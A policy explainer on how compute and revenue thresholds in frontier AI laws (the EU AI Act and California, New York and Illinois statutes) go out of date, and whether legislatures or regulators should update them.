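# Updating the Thresholds in Frontier AI Laws

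## What a threshold in a frontier AI law does and why it goes out of date

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The European Union passed one in 2024 as part of the AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted their own. Lawmakers worry that the strongest models could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without a human in charge, or escape their developers' control. Only a few companies train models that might do this, and lawmakers did not want to impose the same paperwork on everyone else who works with AI. They therefore set thresholds, numbers written in law above which a developer or model is subject to extra duties.

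### What the number counts

The main thresholds are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model is a very large collection of numerical settings, which training adjusts repeatedly as the model processes data. Most of the arithmetic consists of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second.

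*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with the Nvidia A100, a common AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations takes roughly 5,300 chips running at full speed for ten weeks. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26. These estimates make an optimistic assumption about chip rental and exclude staff and experiments.

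Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers refine it with smaller sets of examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Both the EU and California include post-training in the total.

### Why lawmakers chose a number, and this one

Lawmakers care about danger, but training compute is only indirectly related to it. Heim and Koessler describe three links between them. More compute goes with fewer prediction errors, fewer errors go with greater abilities, and greater abilities go with greater risk. None of these links is exact, and Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

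The reasons for using compute anyway are mostly practical. Regulating by what a model can do would be more direct, but as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, people often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release. A company has to plan the compute for a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, so it can work out before it starts whether the law will apply. The calculation is simple, and a cloud provider can confirm it from usage records without seeing the model's design. A compute threshold is also hard to cheat, at least with a given training method, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it gets a weaker model. By comparison, a developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model less capable. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares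 start-ups and university labs.

An article in JOLT Digest, the online supplement to a student-edited law journal at Harvard, questions whether FLOP is a good measure but accepts the legal need for a bright line, because a qualitative test with many parts would leave companies unsure whether the rules covered them.

Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should work as a first filter, picking out models for a closer examination that is then used to determine what precautions the developer must take. On this view, the cruder the measure, the lighter the duties it should trigger by itself. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also judge compute the best measure available before a model's release, in a study for the European Commission's research service that is also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*. Heim co-wrote both papers, so they should not count as two independent assessments.

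### The numbers in force

The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Under this systemic-risk presumption, the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

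California's law, SB 53, has two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, must publish a transparency report when releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

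New York and Illinois have adopted the same definitions, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary for the think tank Center for Data Innovation. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for any of these numbers. The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Erben and colleagues think EU legislators probably picked 10^25 to cover models as capable as the best of the time. Recital 111 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to an "initial threshold" and calls for later adjustment. So each figure reflects the state of the industry around 2023.

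### Why the numbers go stale

The most obvious reason thresholds go out of date is that training runs get bigger. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues, while the price of a given amount of computing fell. A threshold set above every existing model therefore ends up above some models and below others, even if the law stays the same. xAI's Grok 3 crossed 10^26 operations in February 2025, less than two years after Biden's order, and Maldonado expects hundreds of models to do so by 2030.

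Better algorithms also make thresholds go out of date, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model needs just over 10^26 operations today, which puts it above California's threshold. Even at the slowest of those rates, a developer could match it a year from now with about 3.4 × 10^25, well under that threshold. In a little over two years, the required compute would drop below the EU's threshold as well. If the laws stayed the same, a model as capable as one they cover today could then trigger none of their duties.

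Compute used after pretraining further complicates the count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore it, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and, excluding a small robotics model, at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. That advice is now out of date. A year later, Erben and colleagues reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, to improve its reasoning. Counting those operations, as the EU and California do, solves only part of the problem, because an operation in post-training can improve a particular skill far more than one in pretraining. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Even at the low end, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could perform like an unimproved one trained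 with 10^26.

None of the thresholds counts the compute used to run a model after training. Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they run for longer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that compute at use and compute in training can partly substitute for each other, so a law that counts only training compute may underestimate a model's real-world impact. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute thresholds and finds that no regime attaches a duty to compute at use. A developer can therefore make a finished model more capable by running it for longer, without changing its legal status.

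Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, has a similar effect because the small model gains much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the compute. New York's law covered distilled models by name until amendments in March 2026 removed them.

Revenue thresholds go out of date through inflation and company growth. SB 53's definition isn't adjusted for inflation, so the $500 million threshold falls a little every year in real terms. At 3% inflation, it would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, which is a slow change compared with changes in compute. Company growth matters more, because the test is supposed to pick out well-resourced developers, and revenue that looks large in a young industry may look ordinary in a mature one. There is little evidence on how quickly this will happen. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*,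 a note for the accounting firm's clients, finds that only a few companies may currently meet both the revenue and compute tests, and suggests from recent trends that this will change.

### The two errors

A stale threshold can cover too many models, or it can miss the dangerous ones.

Suppose that in 2030, when computing is cheap, a supermarket group trains a general-purpose model to answer customers and help with stock orders. Free models have been able to do everything it does for years. But the training run takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations and the group's grocery revenue is far above $500 million, so under SB 53 it is a large frontier developer and must write a catastrophic-risk framework. Maldonado calls this sort of burden a compliance tax and adds that it makes an exceptional regime less targeted. The regulator's staff must also read the supermarket's filings alongside those of the companies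 at the frontier.

Suppose that a forty-person company uses the best methods of 2030 to train a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, then puts it through intensive reinforcement learning on laboratory work. The model gives expert-level help in making a pathogen more transmissible, but it falls below both the EU and California thresholds. California law does not require the company to publish a transparency report, and it encourages but does not require the company to report incidents.

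The EU has a partial remedy for each case. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider above 10^25 may contest the presumption by showing that its model does not present a systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the line as a systemic risk, but that would work against the forty-person company only if the Commission found out about the model in time. SB 53 has no way to add or exempt an individual model.

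Changing the number alone doesn't fix both errors. Raising it would exempt the supermarket along with more companies like the small laboratory firm, while lowering it enough to cover that firm would also cover a great many supermarkets.

California's politicians knew that a threshold could go out of date before they passed SB 53. Its failed predecessor, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Critics objected that, without a way to update the threshold, the bill might come to cover routine models while missing smaller, more efficient ones of real concern (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, warning of "a false sense of security" (quoted in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*). The legislature then acknowledged the problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind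 the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may be needed when they do.

### Keeping a threshold current

There are four main views on who or what should do the updating:

- The legislature changes the number after a regular review, as California's may once a state department begins sending it yearly recommendations.
- A regulator changes the number, as the European Commission can.
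- A formula moves the number, for instance by keeping it at a tenth of the largest known training run, or by raising a revenue line with inflation.
- The law measures something other than training compute, such as results on tests of dangerous abilities.

Any of these can fail by being slow. Lag is the time between a threshold ceasing to serve its purpose and its revision. An old threshold may therefore have no lag at all, and nobody can measure lag without first settling what the threshold is for. For example, Erben and colleagues want the EU's threshold to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models, and in 2025 they recommended raising it to 10^26 because it already caught too many older ones. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has 10^25, so by their standard the threshold is lagging. Someone who wanted it to track a fixed level of ability would also find it out of date, but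 would want it lowered.

An update can also be prompt but serve the wrong people. Capture occurs when the firms a rule regulates steer the rule or its revision toward their own interest and away from its purpose. Lobbying alone isn't capture, since a company that calls a threshold badly placed may be right. SB 53's revenue threshold shows how hard capture can be to identify. An earlier version of the bill set it at $100 million, and a California State Assembly committee analysis lists the increase to $500 million among changes made to address opponents' concerns. But the legislature had also declared that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a higher threshold does that. Calling the change capture would require showing that developers with revenues between $100 million and $500 million were among those the law needed to reach.

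## The view that the legislature should change the number after a regular review

A threshold determines which companies must obey the law, so setting it is a bigger decision than most of those lawmakers leave to agencies. If California lowered its compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, companies with no duties under the law today would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. If it raised the threshold to 10^27, some companies would no longer have those duties. The strongest argument for leaving this choice to the legislature is that voters can remove legislators.

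Legislatures also change laws in public. A new number requires a bill, committee hearings and recorded votes, and the people it affects can object at each stage. Lawmakers can also question the industry directly. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) describes an October 2026 hearing where a California committee did so. An agency with power over the definition could widen the law under one governor and narrow it under the next, through technical rules that few people outside the industry follow.

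Companies also gain some certainty, because they plan large training runs months ahead and a number in a statute rarely changes without warning. Most new California statutes take effect on 1 January of the following year. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025, for example, so developers had about three months before it took effect.

A legislature can also create a new category with its own measure and duties, rather than only changing the number. Raising a compute threshold misses more dangerous models, while lowering it covers more harmless ones.

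Changing the number through the legislature is slower, and how much the delay matters depends on what the law requires. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If a law mostly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents, covering a few too many companies for a year or two does little harm. Delay is a greater concern when dangerous models fall below the threshold, because the state may then receive no report at all.

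### California's yearly review

SB 53 sets a fixed number as its threshold and requires an agency to review it regularly and advise the legislature, but the agency cannot change it. Before passing the bill, lawmakers removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation.

The idea of regular updates came up early. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a working group on frontier AI policy, which published a draft report in 2025. Responding to that draft, the Institute for Law & AI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025) agreed that the state would need to update its thresholds and warned that plain numbers were especially likely to become obsolete, partly because of distillation and more efficient algorithms.

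The California Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027 and new ones every year after that. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, lists three definitions for review and states an aim for each.

| Definition | What it covers now | What it should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | General-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and other material changes | Models at the frontier of AI development |
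| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier |
| Large frontier developer | Frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Well-resourced frontier developers |

These aims largely settle what the threshold is for. "At the frontier" describes a position relative to other models, so the right number rises as the leading companies train larger ones. The supermarket group of 2030, for example, fits all three current definitions but is nowhere near the frontier, so the department would have good grounds to recommend a change that exempts it. But the statute gives the department little basis for lowering the threshold to cover the forty-person company with a small model that is dangerous in the laboratory, because the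 legislature's findings leave models behind the frontier to future legislation.

Commentators differ on the purpose of the review. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes it as protection against "scope creep", in which more developers cross a fixed line as computing gets cheaper. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also warns that a static threshold could miss new models that are just as powerful but took less compute to train. The wording of the aims fits Orrick's reading better.

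In making its recommendations, the department must take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations;
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell, before they start training or deploying a model, that the law will cover them;
- how complicated it is to work out who is covered, with a preference for simpler tests;
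- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

The preferences for early, simple and verifiable answers all favour training compute, since these are its main practical advantages over a test of dangerous abilities. Revenue also meets them fairly well, since a company knows its revenue for last year, although outsiders may struggle to check a private company's figure. The list therefore makes it easier for the department to recommend changing the number than to recommend changing the kind of measure.

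The list leaves out how dangerous the models just above and just below the line are, and what compliance costs the companies. The department could still consider both, since it must assess evidence relevant to the purposes of the law as a whole, and stakeholders will presumably raise them.

If a federal statute or regulation defines the same terms, the department must align its recommendations with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. It need only consider international standards, and the EU's threshold may not count as one. For now, there is little federal law to align with. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that introduced the 10^26 figure, and Newsom complained in November 2026 that the federal government had still created no meaningful oversight of AI.

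A federal law might also make the question moot. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal from June 2026 that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. California could then copy the federal definition into its law but be unable to enforce that law.

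Once the department has its recommendations, its only remaining duty is to send them to the legislature in a report. No committee has to hold a hearing on the report, and no member has to turn it into a bill. A bill would need to pass both houses and get the governor's signature. If nobody introduces one, the old definitions stay in force and the department starts its review again the next year.

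### The first cycle

The first review began with a public consultation. The California Department of Technology put a form on its website, with a separate field for each definition, and held information sessions on how to use it. Individuals and organisations could respond, but the department would review only responses submitted through the form before 1 June 2026.

The department told people not to include confidential or proprietary information, and reserved the right to publish every response with the sender's name. These rules make the consultation more open but may make it less informative, because many developers treat the compute used to train their best models as a trade secret. The department needs those figures to judge where the frontier is, and may have to rely on outside estimates.

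The responses do not appear to be public yet, so it is not known what developers, academics and open-source groups asked for. The report does not seem to be out either. The register of agency reports, in the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August 2026, but the report is not due until January 2027. The register lists a due date every 1 January, with no end date.

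This process is slow compared with the industry. Even if the department reports on time, a legislator introduces a bill to carry out its advice, and the governor signs it in autumn 2027, the new number would normally take effect in January 2028, nineteen months after the public consultation closed. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, it would grow about nine- to thirteenfold in that time, so a number chosen to match the frontier of June 2026 would be roughly ten times too low when it took effect.

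Meanwhile, developers would need less compute to reach any given level of ability. The Reason Foundation estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 16 months, which is slower than other estimates. Even at that rate, by January 2028 a developer could match a model from June 2026 with less than half the compute.

The department can reduce the problem by recommending a number for the year when it will apply, but then it has to forecast the size of future training runs. Lawmakers could also move faster by passing an urgency statute, which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

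### New York and Illinois

New York gives its regulator more power than California does. The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking authority as broad. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the office will receive developers' safety reports, which the original bill would have sent to the attorney general.

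The New York department's broad rulemaking power probably doesn't extend to the thresholds. The department can add detail to the law, including further reporting duties, but an agency with a general power to carry out a statute cannot normally replace a number that the legislature wrote into it. Unless the act expressly provides otherwise, changing the 10^26 or $500 million figure will take a new law.

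New York's legislature has already rewritten a definition quickly. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The original version covered models above 10^26 operations with training costs of about $100 million, and some smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build. By 27 March 2026 Hochul had signed amendments that replaced this scheme with California's. The change took about three months, but lawmakers had already agreed to it when she signed the first version, and no company had yet had to comply.

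Illinois also follows California's definitions in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the law is the first to require independent audits of frontier developers. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799*, would have adopted a version of California's review, with the state's Department of Innovation and Technology reviewing the definitions and recommending updates. That bill went to the House Rules Committee in February 2026, and lawmakers passed SB 315 instead. It is less clear whether SB 315 itself requires a review.

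Because the three laws are similar, developers can use one calculation to find out whether all three apply. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". But the states have no common way to change the threshold. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 and the other states kept theirs, a developer with a model at 3 × 10^26 would have no duties in California and full duties in New York and Illinois. The five considerations in SB 53 include federal and international thresholds but not those of other states, so the department doesn't have to weigh this mismatch, although New York and Illinois could bring it up in a consultation.

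Laws in more states may add to the difficulty. The Reason Foundation points to a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. It recommends that states keep their definitions aligned by following the same national and international standards.

### The proposals of November and December 2026

While the Department of Technology worked on its first review, other parts of the California government were planning much heavier regulation. In September 2026 Newsom ordered a group of experts to recommend updates to the state's AI safety laws. The Government Operations Agency, which worked with the group, published the resulting report on 18 November.

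*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, summarises the recommendations. The state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

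The baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies". Taken literally, that would remove the threshold for this part of the law, so the supermarket group and the forty-person laboratory company would both have to comply. But the same announcement refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", so legislators might still need to define which models count as powerful. They would also have to decide who counts as an AI company, which could be harder than choosing a number.

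These ideas may soon become bills. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Department of Technology's report is due that month.

A second proposal is the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on how much of their computing power goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports. The bill would also cap the share of computing power that a company may spend on recursive self-improvement, and make companies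 wait before using a new model internally to train others. California's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust the cap and the waiting period every three months.

Becker said that the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, without naming them. Growth in training runs would not make such a rule outdated, since there are always five labs at the top. But the rule creates problems that a compute threshold avoids. Someone has to decide how to measure speed. A lab in sixth place could be almost as advanced as the one in fifth and have none of its duties. And because a lab's place depends on what its rivals do, it cannot work out in advance whether the bill will cover it. The Department of Technology must consider whether labs can do this when it reviews SB 53.

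On the same day, lawmakers introduced another package that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A moratorium on an activity may not need a size threshold, though its scope would then depend on how the law defined self-improving AI.

None of these proposals cancels the yearly review. SB 53's definitions still decide who must publish a safety framework or report incidents to the state, and the department still has to say whether they need updating. But the new proposals could make its advice less important. If the strictest duties apply to five named labs and the basic ones apply to everybody, it will matter little whether SB 53's threshold is 10^26 or 10^27. On the other hand, a legislature already rewriting its AI laws could easily add new definitions to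 one of the bills, and it will have the department's report available.

### Nothing obliges lawmakers to act

The main objection is that the legislature can ignore the advice. The Reason Foundation expects the threshold to need updating "time and time again" and doubts that the department can persuade lawmakers each time. Regular reviews also don't guarantee changes. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission reviewed its wealth and income test for private investors in 2015, 2019 and 2023, and left the dollar amounts unchanged each time.

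Defenders of the approach can reply that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and often legislates on AI. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe a session that produced measures on employers, chatbots, advertisers, healthcare providers and attorneys, the second such slate in two years. Lawmakers also replaced SB 1047 with SB 53 within a year of Newsom's veto, dropping the $100 million training-cost test and adding a revenue test. On this view, lawmakers who can write a new frontier AI law in a year can surely change a number in an existing one.

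That shows lawmakers have the time and interest to legislate on AI, but it is weaker evidence that they will update the thresholds. A bill on chatbots or self-improving AI has a sponsor who wants credit for it, and often follows a recent scandal. A bill that changes 10^26 to 10^27 is dull and looks like deregulation, while one that lowers the number invites opposition from the companies it would newly cover. In the two quick rewrites, in California and New York, the governor had refused to accept the law as written, so lawmakers had to change the definitions to get the law they wanted. A routine update will lack that pressure, because California's lawmakers keep SB 53 even if they ignore the Department of Technology's report.

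There is also some reason to expect the first choice to last. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, counts which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The report also notes that acting too early can entrench a bad policy, so a legislature may hesitate for a reason other than neglect. If it leaves the number alone, outsiders cannot tell from the statute whether it read the recommendation and disagreed or never looked.

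Lawmakers could fix that with little effort by requiring a committee to hold a hearing on each report and publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting the advice. They could go further and let the department's number take effect unless they passed a bill to stop it. The threshold would then change even if lawmakers did nothing, but the department would in practice be choosing who has to obey the law, as the European Commission already can in the EU.

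## The view that a regulator should be able to change the number

Under this view, the legislature sets an initial threshold in the law and states its purpose, and a regulator can later change the number without a new law. The EU's AI Act works this way. President Biden gave a federal department a comparable task by executive order in 2023, and California's legislature passed a bill with a similar clause in 2024.

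### The case for giving a regulator the power

A regulator can change a threshold without finding a sponsor, winning committee time or assembling a majority. Legislators get little credit for routine changes to a number, but making them is part of the job for an official responsible for the threshold. A regulator can also correct a badly chosen number this way, so it need not last for years.

Regulators also learn things that legislators don't. California's consultation excluded confidential information, but the EU's AI Office can demand technical documentation from a developer and order an independent evaluation of a model, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. The office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. If it uses these powers regularly, it should have a better idea than a legislative committee of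 what a model trained with 10^25 operations can do.

How much better a regulator would do depends on its staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers began (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission competes with private companies for AI specialists and so relies partly on outside scientists and safety firms (Bertuzzi (2026), *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders complain that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including compute figures (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

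The argument is strongest for a national law in the United States. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, made it in a November 2025 paper against using SB 53 as the model for a federal law. ARI accepts that California can probably manage without giving an agency this power, because its legislature is active enough to amend the law when needed, but points out that updating a federal law can take years even when most people agree on the change. It wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which models and developers are covered, which incidents they must report and what their safety frameworks must contain. Without that power, ARI warns, Congress could lock in a standard that cannot keep up with the technology.

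A federal law that overrides state laws, as the House proposal of June 2026 would for three years, would make the problem worse. If the federal threshold became outdated in that time, California could not adopt a better one.

The argument assumes that an agency with the power to change the threshold will use it. The best evidence on this comes from the EU, where the Commission has had that power since August 2024.

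### How the EU changes the number

The Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act, a measure by which it amends non-essential parts of an EU law. It has used the same instrument to raise the size limits in EU accounting law. For the AI Act, the steps are as follows:

1. The Commission concludes that the number no longer reflects the state of the art.
2. It drafts the act and consults experts chosen by each member state. It normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
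3. It adopts the act and immediately notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit.
4. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If both tell the Commission early that they won't object, the wait ends there.
5. If neither objects, the act enters into force.

Parliament and the Council can each veto the act, but neither can amend it. A veto in Parliament takes a majority of all its members (361 of 720), not just of those voting. In the Council it takes at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A new threshold can therefore take effect without majority support in either body, as long as neither gathers enough votes for a veto.

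A regulator can change the number quickly. Suppose the Commission published a draft on 1 February 2027 and adopted it on 1 April. If nobody objected or asked for more time, the new number could apply from the start of July, five months after the draft. At its recent growth rate, training compute would not quite double in that time, but it would grow roughly nine- to thirteenfold over the nineteen months that California's route could take. The five months don't include the research needed to choose a number, but the Commission has had a study recommending 10^26 since 2025.

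Either Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to change the number at any time, but any new number the Commission has already set stays in force. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the latest amendments to the Act, sets out the current terms. The power lasts five years from 1 August 2024, and the Commission must report on it at least nine months before that period ends. It then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end.

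#### A duty without a date

Under Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. "Shall" makes this a duty, which is more than California's legislature has accepted for itself. But the Commission judges when a change is necessary, and the article sets no deadline and requires no regular review.

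Article 51(3), which covers the compute threshold, sets neither a yearly review nor a fixed deadline, though EU lawmakers have imposed both elsewhere. The European Commission (2025) says in its answers to common questions that it must review the Act's list of high-risk uses every year, and it mentions no such duty for the compute threshold. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to adopt a delegated act on overlapping product-safety rules by 2 August 2027.

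In 2015 Sweden won a case against the Commission for failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but that law had set a deadline of December 2013. There is no deadline for updating the AI threshold, so a government suing over it would first have to prove that a change had become necessary, and judges tend to leave such technical assessments to the Commission.

#### What counts as non-essential

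Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may let the Commission supplement or amend only its non-essential elements, and the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. Parliament and the Council must decide the essential elements themselves. In a 2012 case about patrols at sea borders, the EU's Court of Justice held that provisions are essential if adopting them requires political choices that belong to the legislature.

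The best argument for letting the Commission change the threshold is that the legislature already made the political choice when it decided to regulate models with high-impact capabilities. The threshold affects which companies must assess systemic risks, but it only creates a presumption that a model has those capabilities, and a provider can contest it. On this reading, the Commission could raise the threshold to 10^26 without difficulty, because it would still pick out the most advanced models. The Commission would have a much weaker case if it lowered the threshold so far that ordinary models fell under duties meant for frontier models. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

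Within that limit, the European Commission can raise or lower the number, and it has suggested introducing additional thresholds. Article 51(3) also lets it supplement the benchmarks and indicators for judging capabilities, so it could rely less on compute without going back to Parliament.

### Correcting single cases without changing the number

A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Both mechanisms correct misclassifications without changing the number.

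A provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an article from the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, explains that the provider can then argue that the model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks". The argument must be based on what the model can do. If the supermarket group from the earlier example offered its model in the EU, it could submit test results showing that the model was no better than free models released years earlier. The Commission would then accept or reject the argument.

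An exemption granted "exceptionally" works for a few odd cases near a well-placed threshold, but it works poorly when the threshold is stale, because most of the models above it may then be ordinary. Each provider must still notify the regulator, gather evidence and wait for an answer, and a small office has to read every file. Raising the number would exempt all the ordinary models at once.

For a model below the threshold, the Commission can begin a designation itself or act on a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used and the number of users. For models that work as agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Under the annex, a model counts as having a high impact on the market once at least 10,000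 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can also update these criteria by delegated act.

Designation could reach the forty-person company with the small laboratory model, since the number of operations doesn't matter if the model's abilities match those of the most advanced ones. But designation covers one model at a time, so a second company that copied the method would have no extra duties until the Commission noticed its model and designated it too. Outside experts can alert the Commission, but it appointed their panel only in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, almost two years after the Act entered into force.

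Because of this flexibility, developers cannot calculate in advance whether officials will find their model's impact equivalent to that of the frontier. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds in uncertainty by making systemic risk a flexible category. The more often the Commission designates models, the less companies can rely on the number.

Both devices also make it easier to leave an outdated number unchanged. An official can answer any complaint about the 10^25 threshold by pointing out that harmless models can be exempted and dangerous ones added. That may be reasonable for a year or two, while the Commission works out what to change, but it becomes less reasonable as more models exceed the threshold.

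### What the Commission has done since 2023

EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in late 2023, when few if any models had been trained with that much compute. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and within months people were publicly questioning the number.

In February 2025 MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that officials had begun looking for other ways to identify risky models (Bertuzzi (2025), in *Inside the EU's headache to designate AI models 'with systemic risk'*). Reinforcement learning and more efficient training were undermining the compute test before the rules had started to apply.

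That spring Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that a company could reach frontier abilities with less compute. Regnier said the threshold "should be adjusted over time" and that the Commission should add benchmarks for capabilities. The first development is a reason to raise the threshold, and the second is a reason to lower it. Pinsent Masons noted that raising it would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, and that lowering it would acknowledge what DeepSeek had done.

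By July 2025, most of the pressure was to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped write the EU's code of practice for model developers, also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to contest it. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September. It preferred to keep the change out of its wider package to simplify EU digital law, since it could make the change itself by delegated act.

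The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 with the threshold still at 10^25. The Commission did not change it that autumn.

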